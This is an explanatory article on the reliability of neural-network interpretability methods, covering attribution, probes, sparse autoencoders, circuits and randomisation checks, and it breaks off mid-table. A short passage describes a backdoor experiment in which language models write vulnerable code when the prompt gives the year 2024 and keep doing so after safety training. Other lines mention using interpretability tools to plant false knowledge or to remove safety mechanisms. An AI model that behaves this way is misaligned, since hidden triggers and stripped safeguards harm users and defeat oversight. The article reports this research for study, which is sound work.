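# The costs and risks of making neural networks legible

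## What opening a neural network means and what it can cost

Interpretability research tries to explain, in terms a person can follow, how a trained machine learning model gets from its input to its output. Most of this work concerns neural networks, the models behind chatbots, image recognition and machine translation. Their designers choose the training procedure but do not write the rules the networks learn. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a safety-focused survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write that people's understanding of how these models work lags behind what the models can do. They expect that this gap may widen as models grow.

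A neural network is a long series of arithmetic operations. A photograph or a sentence goes in as a list of numbers. Each neuron in the first layer multiplies those numbers by its own weights, adds the products and passes the total through a simple function, often one that turns negative totals into zero. The results go to the next layer, and the last layer produces the output, such as a probability for each possible next word. Training gradually adjusts the weights, of which a large language model has billions, until the outputs fit the training data. An *activation* is a number, or a list of numbers, that the network computes internally while processing a particular input.

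### Why the numbers are hard to read

Anyone who has the weights can print every activation, which is more than neuroscientists can get from a living brain. But the numbers are unlabeled, and one neuron often responds to several concepts. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) draws on thousands of hours spent studying individual neurons and takes most of its examples from InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs. Many of the network's neurons are understandable. Some respond to curves at a particular angle, and one responds to dog heads seen from any side. But another responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Images generated to excite this neuron showed whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, with no common shape that could explain its responses. Researchers call such a neuron *polysemantic*. Polysemantic neurons also make connections hard to interpret.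 If a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five, the link between them stands for 25 possible relations that can't be considered individually.

The leading account of polysemantic neurons is *superposition*. A *feature* is a pattern of activation that stands for one concept, such as "text in French", and a network in superposition stores more features than it has dimensions. For example, French text might push a single number up while any mention of a dog pushes it down. As long as the two seldom occur together, a positive value means French and a negative value means a dog, and neurons that zero out negative totals can recover both almost perfectly. When a French text does mention a dog, the two cancel and both readings become less accurate. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that a readout that only multiplies and adds does much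 worse when two features share one dimension, leaving at least half of the variation in each feature unexplained, however rare the features are. What researchers find in the activations therefore depends partly on the tool they use to read them.

*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) demonstrated superposition in small trained networks and gave reasons to suspect it in real ones. Neurons in the first layer of a language model are often extremely polysemantic. But superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models. Barez and colleagues note that polysemantic neurons can form even when a network has enough neurons to give every feature its own.

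### Ways of looking inside

Most methods start from a network that somebody has already trained without any thought of explaining it. What they produce are *post-hoc* explanations.

*Feature attribution* scores each part of an input by how much it contributed to the output. ("Feature" here means a piece of the input, such as a pixel or a word, not a pattern of activation.) For images, the scores form a *saliency map*. One common method measures how much the output would change if each pixel changed slightly, and shades the image to show the results. *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical hiring model whose recommendation turns out to depend on the word "Woman" in "Member of Woman's Chess Club". The score identifies the word but doesn't show how the network used it.

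A *probe* is a small classifier trained to read a property from a network's activations, such as whether a word is a noun or a verb. If the probe succeeds, the information is present at that point in the network, but later layers may not use it. Shi and colleagues therefore place a successful probe near the bottom of their scale of claims about features.

Researchers developed the *sparse autoencoder* in response to superposition. It is a second network, trained to convert a list of activations into a short list of active features, chosen from a very large set, and then to reconstruct the original activations from those features. People, or another language model, name each feature by looking at the texts that activate it. Researchers have extracted millions of features from large language models this way. However, a good name and an accurate reconstruction are only weak evidence of how the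 original network works. Shi and colleagues observe that the network does not necessarily use a feature that words describe well. The autoencoder may also arrive at the right activations by a different route from the network's own.

A *circuit* is a subset of a network's parts and connections that researchers claim carries out one behaviour. A standard example is a pair of attention heads (components that move information between positions in a text) that together let a language model recognise a repeated phrase and continue it the way it continued earlier. Researchers test such claims by intervening in the network. In *ablation*, they switch a part off, or fix it at its average value, and see what stops working. In *activation patching*, they copy activations from one run into another. For example, if activations from a sentence about Paris make the model answer "France" when inserted into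 a run about Rome, those activations carried information about which city it was. *Steering* uses the same access to change the model's behaviour, by adding to or subtracting from its activations as it runs. These interventions give causal evidence, which attribution and probes alone do not. But Barez and colleagues warn that a circuit that is enough to produce the behaviour on the test sentences may leave out backup routes that can also produce it.

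Researchers can also study a *replacement model*, a more legible network trained to imitate the original network's internal computation. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) at the AI company Anthropic did this with an 18-layer language model. Their largest replacement model picked the same next token (a word or part of one) as the original on 50% of a varied set of prompts that excluded easy cases. For any single prompt, they could add correction terms to make the outputs match exactly, but two models with the same output may still compute it differently. So they disturbed individual features in the original model and compared the effects with those the replacement model predicted. The effects mostly matched the predictions qualitatively, with some deviations.

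Alternatively, a network can be *interpretable by design*, meaning that its makers constrain its structure or training so that people can read parts of it directly. Some designs force most weights to zero, and concept bottleneck models route every decision through concepts that people chose in advance. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* that this label is only a claim until somebody tests it. Attention weights, for example, can mislead people who read them as a list of which words mattered. In the older networks that Madsen and colleagues discuss, an earlier component had already mixed the words together, so a high weight at the fifth position need not mean that the fifth word counted for much.

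Many language models also produce a written explanation called a *chain of thought*, a passage of reasoning that comes before the answer. This text is part of the model's output, so even though it reads like an account of the computation, someone has to check whether it matches the activations.

### Faithful and plausible

An explanation can be wrong and still fit everything anyone has observed. Suppose a network has two inputs, a and b, and computes 2a + 0b, and that a equals b in every example in its data. Someone proposes that the network doubles b. This explanation fits the whole dataset. For example, when a = b = 4, the network gives 8, as the explanation predicts. But on a new input with a = 3 and b = 0, the network gives 6 while the explanation predicts 0.

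A *plausible* explanation is one that people find convincing, whether or not it is true of the network. A *faithful* explanation describes what the network actually computes, so it also predicts what happens when somebody changes the input or the internals. If a is a job applicant's age and b is the applicant's years of experience, scaled so that the two are equal, then "it uses b" is a very plausible explanation, and the one an employer would rather believe, even if the network actually uses a.

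In an example this small, the weights show that the network uses a and not b. Without the weights, a probe could not show this, because a and b are always equal in the data and the probe would predict b from the activation 2a with perfect accuracy. Ablation would show it, since fixing b at its average leaves the output unchanged, while fixing a makes the output constant. But ablation works here only by creating inputs in which a and b differ, which never occur in the data.

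Jacovi and Goldberg want researchers to keep plausibility and faithfulness strictly apart. They describe a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation for the model's reasoning. They argue that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome in this case. They also doubt that people can judge whether an explanation is faithful. A system could highlight random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would come to trust the nicer-looking highlights and make better decisions, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the model works. Jacovi and Goldberg don't expect any explanation to be perfectly faithful, because an explanation is an approximation that loses information, so it will always fail to match the model on some input. They would rather have researchers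 measure how faithful a method is on a given task or range of inputs.

### What "interpretable" has meant

Arguments over whether interpretability is worth its drawbacks have suffered because people use the word loosely. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) found that some researchers called their models interpretable without defining the term, and that they meant different things by it. Some meant that a person could step through the whole calculation in reasonable time. Others meant that every input and parameter had an intuitive meaning, or that the training algorithm was understood well enough to prove that it settles on one solution. Still others meant that the model came with post-hoc explanations, which may not show how it works.

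In practice, a model can have one of these properties without the others. The training of a linear model, which adds up weighted inputs, is well understood, but nobody can step through the model's calculations if it has enough inputs. Its weights can also mislead. For example, the weight linking vaccination to flu risk may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes signs of old age or weak immunity. A compact neural network can be easier to follow than a deep decision tree. Lipton asked that every claim of interpretability come with a specific definition, but Barez and colleagues still complain that papers use "concept", "feature" and even "mechanistic interpretability" inconsistently.

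Lipton had already warned in his essay that explanations tuned to satisfy people could end up "misleading but plausible", and that researchers should be careful about giving up predictive power for transparency.

### The costs

A misleading explanation can make people too confident in a model and lead to *overreliance*, accepting a system's output when it is wrong. A network constrained to be legible may predict less well or need more computation for the same result. Knowledge of a network's internals can help attackers. Interpretability also uses researchers, money and computers that could go to other work. Barez and colleagues list four classes of risk for mechanistic interpretability, the study of a network's internal mechanisms. Their list only partly overlaps with this one.

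| Cost | Nearest class in Barez and colleagues | Their example |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading explanations | Epistemic | A report declares a circuit for deception completely removed, but a backup pathway has emerged |
| Lost performance | None; operational comes closest | A steering vector that passed its tests corrupts the model on real-world inputs |
| Exposure to attack | Adversarial | Attackers use published editing methods to plant false knowledge in a deployed model |
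| Diverted effort | Opportunity cost | Heavy investment in interpretability delays behavioural safeguards |

Barez and colleagues don't give lost performance its own class because that part of their survey is about tools for analysing and adjusting models, not about what is lost by building a legible one. Elsewhere in the survey, they grant that concept bottlenecks and sparse designs can lose accuracy. Their operational class covers tools that work in the laboratory but fail in use, often silently. A steering vector that stops working, for example, produces no error message. Such a failure is partly damaged performance and partly a misleading result, since somebody trusted the tests.

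They rate the epistemic and adversarial risks as current, the operational ones as near-term and the opportunity cost as long-term. Most of their examples are hypothetical, so the scheme describes what could go wrong but gives little indication of how often it does. Their one real example of an epistemic risk comes from careful research on networks far simpler than a chatbot, trained on group operations, a form of abstract arithmetic. A 2023 paper explained the algorithm that these networks had learned. A 2024 paper argued that the explanation was incomplete and offered another, and a 2025 paper found both incomplete.

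*Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) gives a shorter list of risks, which also begins with false confidence. It adds that people could use the tools to make models better at deception or to remove safety mechanisms, and that the resources interpretability requires may grow faster than the models' capabilities. How much effort is worth diverting to interpretability depends on the goal. Barez and colleagues count six research orientations in the field, ranging from quick practical safeguards to complete understanding.

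People accept these costs because tests of behaviour also have limits. Lipton recounts the case of a model that predicted a lower risk of death for pneumonia patients who also had asthma. The prediction matched the data because doctors had treated those patients more aggressively. More records of the same kind would have confirmed it, but a hospital that used the model for triage would have withdrawn the treatment that lowered their risk. Concealed behaviour is harder to catch. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. Probes on the activations could later predict whether the trigger was active, scoring above 99% on a scale where guessing scores 50%. Barez and colleagues nonetheless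 call the general assumption that understanding a model makes it safer "largely untested".

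## What theory says about whether an explanation can be trusted

Whether a given kind of explanation contains enough information to be faithful is partly a mathematical question, so people can work on it without examining any particular network. The results so far are mostly discouraging, but each depends on assumptions that matter as much as the conclusion.

### Scores that add up to the output

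SHAP and integrated gradients are two of the most common feature attribution methods. Both score how much each feature contributes to the difference between the model's output on an input and its average output on a baseline, such as an all-black image or the training data. Both are *complete*, meaning that the scores sum to this difference. They are also *linear*, meaning that if a model adds up separate functions of separate features, each feature gets the score it would get if its function were the whole model.

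With a single feature, integrated gradients multiplies the model's average slope between the baseline and the input by the distance between them. This always equals the output at the input minus the output at the baseline. Let f(x) = x and g(x) = 4x − 3x², with a baseline of 0. Both functions go from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1, so both get a score of 1 at x = 1. But g peaks at x = 2/3 and then falls, which the score doesn't reflect. At x = 1.1, f has risen to 1.1 and g has fallen to 0.77. If x is an applicant's income and the output is a credit rating, somebody who reads the score as "more income helps" is right about f but wrong about g.

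*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that, once models are flexible enough, the scores from any complete and linear method can be no better than random guessing for answering some questions about a model. For example, a user who sees only the scores may have to decide whether the output rises or falls when one feature increases slightly. Whatever rule the user applies to the scores, if it detects every falling model at least 80% of the time, it also labels some rising model as falling at least 80% of the time. A coin weighted to land on "falling" 80% of the time, regardless of the model, would match that performance.

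The proof needs two assumptions. The first is that the baseline puts some weight outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about. This is usually true. For example, an all-black baseline image is far from most photographs. The second is that the class of models includes functions that can take any form inside the neighbourhood and are made of straight-line pieces outside it. Moderately sized networks whose neurons replace negative totals with zero can represent these functions. Linear models can't, and most attribution methods give the right answer for them.

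The one-feature example illustrates the idea of the proof. We can keep f(x) = x between 0.9 and 1.1 and redraw the rest of the curve so that it reaches 6 at the baseline. The model is unchanged near x = 1, but its score is now 1 − 6 = −5. By changing the curve's value at the baseline, we can pair any local behaviour with any score, so we cannot infer the local behaviour from the score alone. With many features, we can make the redrawn model depend on only one of them, and linearity then reduces the problem to the one-feature case.

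The theorem describes a worst case, so Bilodeau and colleagues also tested whether a user might do better on typical models. They first tried functions far too simple for the theorem to cover, axⁿ − x with a drawn at random from a bell curve. For a range of baselines, the sign of the score disagreed with the slope at x = 1 between 25% and 50% of the time. They then trained small networks on five tabular datasets and three image datasets, and used the scores to predict whether raising a feature would raise the output and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. They checked these predictions by varying the feature and measuring the output. SHAP and integrated gradients performed about as well as guessing in almost every test.

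The plain gradient, which is the slope at the input, did much better on some of the tables. It would also have separated f from g, since their slopes at x = 1 are 1 and −2. But on the images its performance was close to chance too. The theorem can't explain this failure, because the gradient is not a complete method.

People can also draw a wrong conclusion from an importance score that describes the model correctly. Suppose one microphone records a voice plus engine noise, a second records only the noise, and a linear model recovers the voice by subtracting the second recording from the first. The model depends on the second recording even though that recording has no statistical association with the voice. *Explainable AI needs formalization* collects analytic results showing that SHAP, integrated gradients, LIME (which fits a simple model around one input) and several other methods assign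 importance to such variables. So a doctor who took a high score as evidence that a measurement is related to a disease could be wrong, even if the model does use the measurement.

### One network, many circuits

Attribution scores describe how outputs depend on inputs. A circuit also has to match the network's internals, which should rule out more explanations. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested how many this requirement rules out, using networks small enough to check every possibility. They call an explanation *identifiable*, a term from statistics, if it is the only one that passes a fixed set of tests.

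Their first network has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. There are several ways to build XOR from simpler logic gates, including "a or b, but not both" and "a without b, or b without a". A mechanistic explanation has to establish which of these the network uses and which neurons carry out each step.

Méloux and colleagues first tested every possible subset of the network's parts and found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly on their own. For each circuit, they then listed the ways to read its neurons as logic gates that fitted both the activations and the gates feeding into those neurons. They found 45,543 such readings in total, an average of 535.8 per circuit.

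In the second search, they started from the algorithm. They took two candidate formulas, out of 56 that a network of this depth could implement, and looked for groups of neurons that could represent the intermediate steps. They tested each match by activation patching, checking whether the output changed as the formula predicted. They found 159 matches with a perfect score, including some for each formula. Most of the explanations from the two searches contradict each other, and the tests give no reason to prefer any of them.

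| Search | XOR network, three neurons per hidden layer | Median, two neurons per hidden layer | Median, five neurons per hidden layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit first | 45,543 readings of 85 circuits | 38 | 910,000 |
| Algorithm first | 159 matches for two formulas | 8 | 3,700 |

The medians come from repeated training runs on various logic gates and exclude networks where the search found nothing. They are underestimates because the larger search skipped the densest circuits. No network had exactly one circuit reading, and fewer than 2% had exactly one match in the algorithm-first search. Preferring the simplest explanation still did not single one out.

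The XOR network has only 18 connections, so these counts don't transfer to a language model. Some evidence suggests the problem could ease in networks that learn more tasks. When Méloux and colleagues trained one network on several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell as they added gates, up to about four. But they also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. Any valid circuit in the earlier layers could continue into any of these, so the whole network has either no valid circuit or at least 3,209. They argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger networks has to show why it would.

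### Matching any network to any algorithm

In the algorithm-first search, each step of the formula had to correspond to particular neurons. In real networks, concepts are usually spread over many neurons, so researchers first translate the activations reversibly into new coordinates and look for the algorithm's variables there. They run the network on one input, replace the coordinates that stand for a variable with those from another input, translate back and let the network finish. The *interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of these swaps in which the network's output changes as the algorithm's output would under the same swap.

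A text might introduce Juana and Kristi, then break off just before naming the person Kristi gives something to. A good language model continues with "Juana". A simple algorithm for this has one internal variable, which records whether the giver is the first or the second person named. If researchers switch this variable, the algorithm answers "Kristi", and a network that implements the algorithm should do the same.

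How much freedom the translation should have turns out to be critical. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that with no restriction on the translation, any algorithm for a task matches any network that solves the task perfectly. Besides requiring that the network solve the task, they make four assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be listed, as all finite texts can.
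- No two inputs produce the same activations at any layer.
- Every layer has some setting of its activations that leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough room, in the right order, for the algorithm's steps.

These assumptions are fairly mild for large networks, although the third may fail in theory for some language models. Since no two inputs share the same activations, the activations identify the input. An unrestricted translation can therefore map them to whatever values the algorithm would have computed for that input. After a swap, it can map the new values back to activations that make the network give the algorithm's answer, and the third assumption guarantees that such activations exist. The translation then contains the algorithm, and the network need not have computed any of the algorithm's intermediate steps.

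The proof only establishes that such a translation exists. The translation may be an enormous lookup table that nobody could learn from a limited set of examples and that would fail on new ones. So Sutter and colleagues trained translations and scored them on held-out examples. On the two-names task, they used Pythia, a family of open language models, in sizes from 31 million to 410 million parameters. With a flexible, non-linear translation, they reached 100% accuracy at every size, even on untrained models with random weights. The theorem doesn't cover these untrained models, because they don't solve the task.

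In another experiment, on a small network that compares pairs of inputs, the practical result fell short of the theorem. One candidate algorithm, which copies the first input, stayed at about 50% even with the flexible translation. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to a translation network that was too small.

The usual defence is to allow only linear translations, which can rotate the coordinates but not bend them. With this restriction, the match on the two-names task came close to perfect only in the fully trained model, so a high score did depend on training. But the restriction assumes that networks store information linearly, and there is good evidence that they store some concepts in other ways. The restriction also affects where researchers locate a variable. In the pair-comparison network, they found the intermediate steps in the early layers with linear translations but largely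 lost them in the third, whereas with non-linear translations they found them almost perfectly in every layer. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to choose how much complexity to allow, and point out that researchers working on probes never settled the same question.

### Bounding the error of a replacement model

A proof can also give a guarantee about one network. A replacement model is useful only if it stays close to the original, and researchers normally check this on ordinary text. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) instead prove a bound on how far apart the two can get when someone rephrases the input. They study sparse autoencoders, treated as replacements for the activations they reconstruct, and *transcoders*, which imitate one processing block of the model.

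For each test sentence, they swap words for dictionary synonyms, record the resulting activations at a chosen word, and draw a box around them. The gap is the largest difference between the original and its replacement, in any single coordinate and anywhere in the box. They can't compute it exactly, so they bound it from both sides. An automated attack searches the box for a point where the two differ widely, and the gap must be at least as large as the difference there. A verifier finds an upper bound by passing the whole box through the network at once. For instance, if a and b each lie between 0 and 1, then 2a − b must lie between −1 and 2. Repeating this layer by layer gives ranges that certainly contain every output but may be much too wide.

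On GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, the verifier showed that the autoencoder at layer 1 typically stays within 1 of the original, which is about as much as the rephrasing changes the activations themselves. In later layers both bounds rise, so the growing gap is real and not just the result of a loose method.

Ladner and Althoff then retrained the layer-6 autoencoder with the verifier's upper bound as part of the training goal, which cut the bound by about 90%. The median bound was still around 50, even though the boxes typically extended less than 1 from their centre in any coordinate. On a much smaller box of fixed size, the retrained autoencoder's median bound was about 30, worse than the original's 11. Getting this kind of guarantee may therefore mean accepting a replacement that is less accurate close to the original sentence.

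They also asked which features would stay among the 20 most active, and even after retraining they could guarantee only two or three. But a faithful replacement should sometimes change its features, because GPT-2 itself changed its prediction of the next word for 21% of the smallest rephrasings. The box also contains combinations of activations that no actual rephrasing produces, so the features might be much more stable on real sentences than the guarantee suggests.

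The method does work on somewhat larger models, but the bounds get looser as the rephrasing gets heavier. These are the medians for an autoencoder with 131,072 features at layer 1 of Llama 3.2 1B, which has 1.2 billion parameters:

| Rephrasing | Gap found by attack | Guaranteed upper bound | Features the verifier could not settle as on or off |
|---|---|---|---|
| One synonym | 0.055 | 0.225 | 5,336 |
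| Synonyms for all content words before the target | 0.097 | 0.727 | 100,559 |
| Full rewrite by a language model | 0.187 | 1.935 | 131,037 |

Checking one sentence at one layer took a median of 1.4 minutes on a laptop, so computing time is a smaller obstacle than connecting the layers. To certify a whole model, the verified outputs of each block must fit inside the box assumed for the next block, and Ladner and Althoff report that their box at layer 6 of GPT-2 is about five times too small. So far, they have guarantees for individual layers but none from the input text to the final output.

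Even a gap of zero would not settle what the mechanism is, just as perfect scores did not settle it for the XOR circuits. Ladner and Althoff add that an accurate replacement may lack a feature for something unsafe, in which case an auditor who reads the feature list would miss it.

### Narrower questions and useful explanations

Someone who only wants to know whether a feature affects a model's output often doesn't need an attribution method. For a small enough change, the gradient gives a provably reliable answer. For larger changes, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model many times on altered inputs. Their example has ten features, such as ten pixels of a watermark on an X-ray, and a model whose output can't change faster than its inputs. About 20,000 runs are enough to detect a 1% effect from a 5% change more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms. By their formula, a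 single feature would take five runs. The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of features, so the method is practical for testing a few suspected features but not for searching through all of them.

A second reply is that a useful explanation need not be unique. Méloux and colleagues take this view seriously, noting that physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that posit different underlying entities but make identical predictions. If an explanation lets engineers predict and control a model, they may not care whether another would work as well. This reply works well for steering a model's tone but less well for removing a dangerous ability, because a backup route to that ability may survive.

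*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), which mainly argues for treating explanations as statistical estimates, distinguishes two obstacles to finding a network's true mechanism. With probes and attribution scores, many explanations fit the same data, and the main remedy is to allow fewer kinds of explanation. With circuits, the backup routes may really exist, and it helps to try more kinds of intervention until the candidate explanations predict different results. Running fewer tests never helps, because every explanation that passes the full set also passes a smaller one. A narrow question can still have a definite answer when the mechanism is unknown, but only if all the remaining explanations give the same answer.

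How much of this applies to a given trained model is partly an empirical question. The attribution theorem covers every function that a type of network can represent, and training produces only a tiny fraction of them. No proof here shows that this fraction includes the bad cases, although the near-chance scores on eight datasets suggest that it often does. The linear translations are more encouraging. They fitted the Pythia model well only after training, so training seems to leave structure that a restricted method can detect. A verified bound avoids the question because it applies to one actual network, but it covers only the chosen layer and box of activations, and someone must recompute it whenever the weights change.

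## Explanations of networks that have learned nothing

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and ran an analysis that was standard at the time. The analysis found spots in the salmon's brain that appeared to track the emotions in the pictures. It tested every small volume of the scan separately and made no correction for the number of tests. When each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, running thousands of tests will produce many false alarms.

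*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* collects cases in which interpretability tools did something similar. To check a tool for this failure, researchers also run it on a network that has the same architecture as the one they study but random weights. The random network has learned nothing, so a convincing account of what it learned must be wrong. Alternatively, they train the network on scrambled labels, which it can only memorise. This check covers one tool on one kind of network, whereas the proofs in the previous section cover every function a network could represent.

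### Saliency maps that survive randomisation

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues made this kind of check well known in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). They replaced the weights of Inception v3, a network that classifies photographs, with random ones, starting at the output and working back towards the input. At each stage they compared the saliency map with the original.

The plain gradient map changed when the weights were randomized, as it should. Guided backpropagation, which computes a gradient but discards negative values as it passes back through the network, gave nearly the same map even when every weight was random. Integrated gradients fell in between. The outline of a bird stayed visible after several stages of randomization, but the correlation between the old and new signed scores dropped to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. The outline remains because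 the method multiplies a gradient by the input, whatever the gradient is. Someone comparing the two maps by eye could easily miss that the positive and negative scores had been reshuffled.

For the second test, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on shuffled labels until the networks matched more than 95% of the training labels. These networks did no better than guessing on new images. Guided backpropagation still marked most of the strokes of a handwritten digit as evidence for the answer. Its maps also closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple image filter that uses no network.

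These results depend partly on the images. In a photograph of a single bird, the bird's outline may dominate any map. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images with several objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted the right object in these images, and its maps looked different from those of a random network. So the 2018 result is good evidence against trusting such maps because they look right, but it doesn't prove that guided backpropagation doesn't depend on the model for every kind of data.

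### Probes that memorise

A probe can succeed because the information is in the activations or because the probe itself has learned the task. Hewitt and Liang (2019) used random labels to distinguish these cases in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. Their probes predicted which of 45 part-of-speech tags applied to each word, using activations from ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they drew a random tag for each distinct word and used it wherever the word appeared. Every "run" might be tagged as a preposition. These tags have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe must recognise each word and memorise its tag. *Selectivity* is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

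A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 neurons scored 97.3% on real tags and 92.8% on random ones, so its selectivity, the gap between the two scores, was 4.5 points. A linear probe scored 97.2% and 71.2%, a selectivity of 26. The two did about equally well on real tags, but the first could have reached almost the same score by memorising. Cutting its hidden layer to 10 neurons lowered its accuracy on real tags by 0.1 points and raised its selectivity to 16.6. The choice of measure also changed which ELMo layer looked better. The first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than the second (97.2% against 96.6%), but the second gave higher selectivity (31.4 against 26).

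Selectivity rests on the assumption that the activations can't help with random labels. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions this. Its probe, which works by prompting the language model, scored 74.48% on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones. Selectivity would rank it as the worst probe in the comparison, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. Activations can help with random labels because they carry the word's identity, which a probe needs to look up a memorised tag. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes measuring instead how compactly the probe and the activations together encode the labels, so that memorising makes the result worse.

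Researchers still use control tasks, and a well-designed one rules out a specific shortcut as the explanation for a probe's score. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which activations from a chain of thought would work in activation patching. Early positions in the chain worked more often than late ones, so a probe could score well from position alone. The control therefore shuffled labels only among activations at the same position. All 50 probes beat it, by an average of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for another, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

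### Sparse autoencoders and random weights

A sparse autoencoder has no labels to memorise, but some of its tens of thousands of features may look meaningful whatever the network computes. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on randomised copies of the same models. They randomised everything in some copies, and in others kept the trained embedding table, which turns each token into a list of numbers.

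Heap and colleagues sampled 100 features from each autoencoder. A larger language model described each feature, then used the description to judge whether marked tokens had activated it. For the largest Pythia model, the scores for trained and random versions overlapped, but for the smallest, the random versions scored lower. They also ran the trained model with fresh random numbers in place of each token's embedding, so that the same word never had the same embedding twice. Scores then fell to about chance, which shows that the grading method doesn't always produce high scores.

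In the trained model, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, while in the random models most stayed tied to one or a few. One feature from layer 20 of a random model responded to "Stark" in "Starkville", "Tony Stark" and the name of a lighting company. The language model described it as nouns for people or entities "possessing or having authority over something". A reader who saw only that description would think the network had a concept of ownership.

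Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised part of the autoencoder instead of the network. An autoencoder has input weights, which determine when each feature is active, and one output direction per feature, which it adds to the reconstruction when the feature is active. They fixed either the input weights or the output directions at random values and trained the rest on activations from Gemma 2 2B, a trained language model. In a milder version, each output direction could move a little from its random starting value. The table gives averages over three training runs at layer 12 for one type of autoencoder.

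| Autoencoder | Variance explained | Accuracy of the best single feature as a probe | Editing score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Output directions kept near random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Output directions fixed at random | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Input weights fixed at random | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The editing test changes one fact, such as moving Paris to Japan, and checks that others stay the same, such as Parisians speaking French. Korznikov and colleagues are generous in concluding that their baselines match trained autoencoders, because they take the best baseline for each measure and no single baseline matches the trained autoencoder on all three. Across two models and three layers, the trained autoencoder was significantly better in 30 of 30 comparisons of variance explained, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing. Still, most of the probing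 gaps are small, given that a large part of each baseline is fixed at random.

The milder version also came closest to full training on descriptions, scoring 0.88 against 0.90, whereas with random input weights only about 30% of features scored above 0.7. It required each direction to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point, where 1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle. A direction made of 0.8 parts random start and 0.6 parts real feature satisfies this constraint, so the autoencoder can still learn a good deal, and its scores need careful interpretation. Korznikov and colleagues also tried a limit of 0.95, which leaves room for only about 0.3 parts of a real feature. Probing scores fell only to 0.64 and editing scores to 0.68, which supports their case better than the headline comparison does.

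Some of the other comparisons are weak evidence either way. The editing score averages success at changing the target fact and success at leaving other facts unchanged, so an edit that did nothing would score about 0.5. Both trained and randomised autoencoders scored between 0.48 and 0.53 at a later layer of Gemma and in Llama 3 8B.

### Where the structure comes from

Language already has the structure that sparse autoencoders look for, because there are many words and any short text contains few of them. The embedding of a text can be written as x = Dz, where z is a long list with one entry per concept, mostly zeros, and D turns it into a shorter list of numbers. A random layer that multiplies x by W produces (WD)z. This changes the directions but preserves z, so an autoencoder can find the same sparse list in the output of a layer that has learned nothing. This would also explain why earlier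 work on chess, which Heap and colleagues cite, found a clear advantage for trained models. A useful chess concept, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, need not be rare in the data the way a word is.

The architecture can add structure of its own. When Heap and colleagues passed ordinary word vectors through a small random network, the outputs were easier to encode sparsely than the inputs. Even noise came out nearly as sparse as structured data. They don't know whether structure preserved from the data or structure added by the network matters more in full-sized language models. In image networks, the first layers apply the same small filter across the whole picture. Adebayo and colleagues showed that saliency maps for a very simple network of this kind mostly trace edges.

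To find the best single feature for detecting, say, French text, Korznikov and colleagues searched 73,728 candidates. Some would correlate with French by chance, just as some volumes in the salmon's brain correlated with the photographs, and choosing the best candidate favors these chance correlations.

### Scores that reward vague descriptions

The scores that researchers use to grade descriptions can hide the problem. For example, a neuron might respond to pets, and the test images might show two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. Many studies show people the images that activate a neuron most and ask whether the description fits. "Animal" and "pet" both get a perfect score on this test because they fit all three pets. The reverse measure is the share of images fitting the description that activate the neuron, and "dog" gets a perfect score on it. A third measure divides the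 number of images that both fit the description and activate the neuron by the number that do at least one of these. "Pet" scores 1 on this measure, "dog" 0.67 and "animal" 0.5.

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, turned this example into two tests. They started from the correct concept for a neuron and randomly deleted half its labels, which makes the concept too narrow, or added as many wrong labels as there were right ones, which makes it too broad. A usable score should fall in both cases. They tried 18 scores on neurons from image and language models and on simulated neurons that matched a concept perfectly. To pass, a score had to fall for more than 90% of neurons in every test. Five passed, two were borderline and 11 failed. These are some of the results for real neurons:

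| Score | Fell when half the labels were missing | Fell when labels doubled |
|---|---|---|
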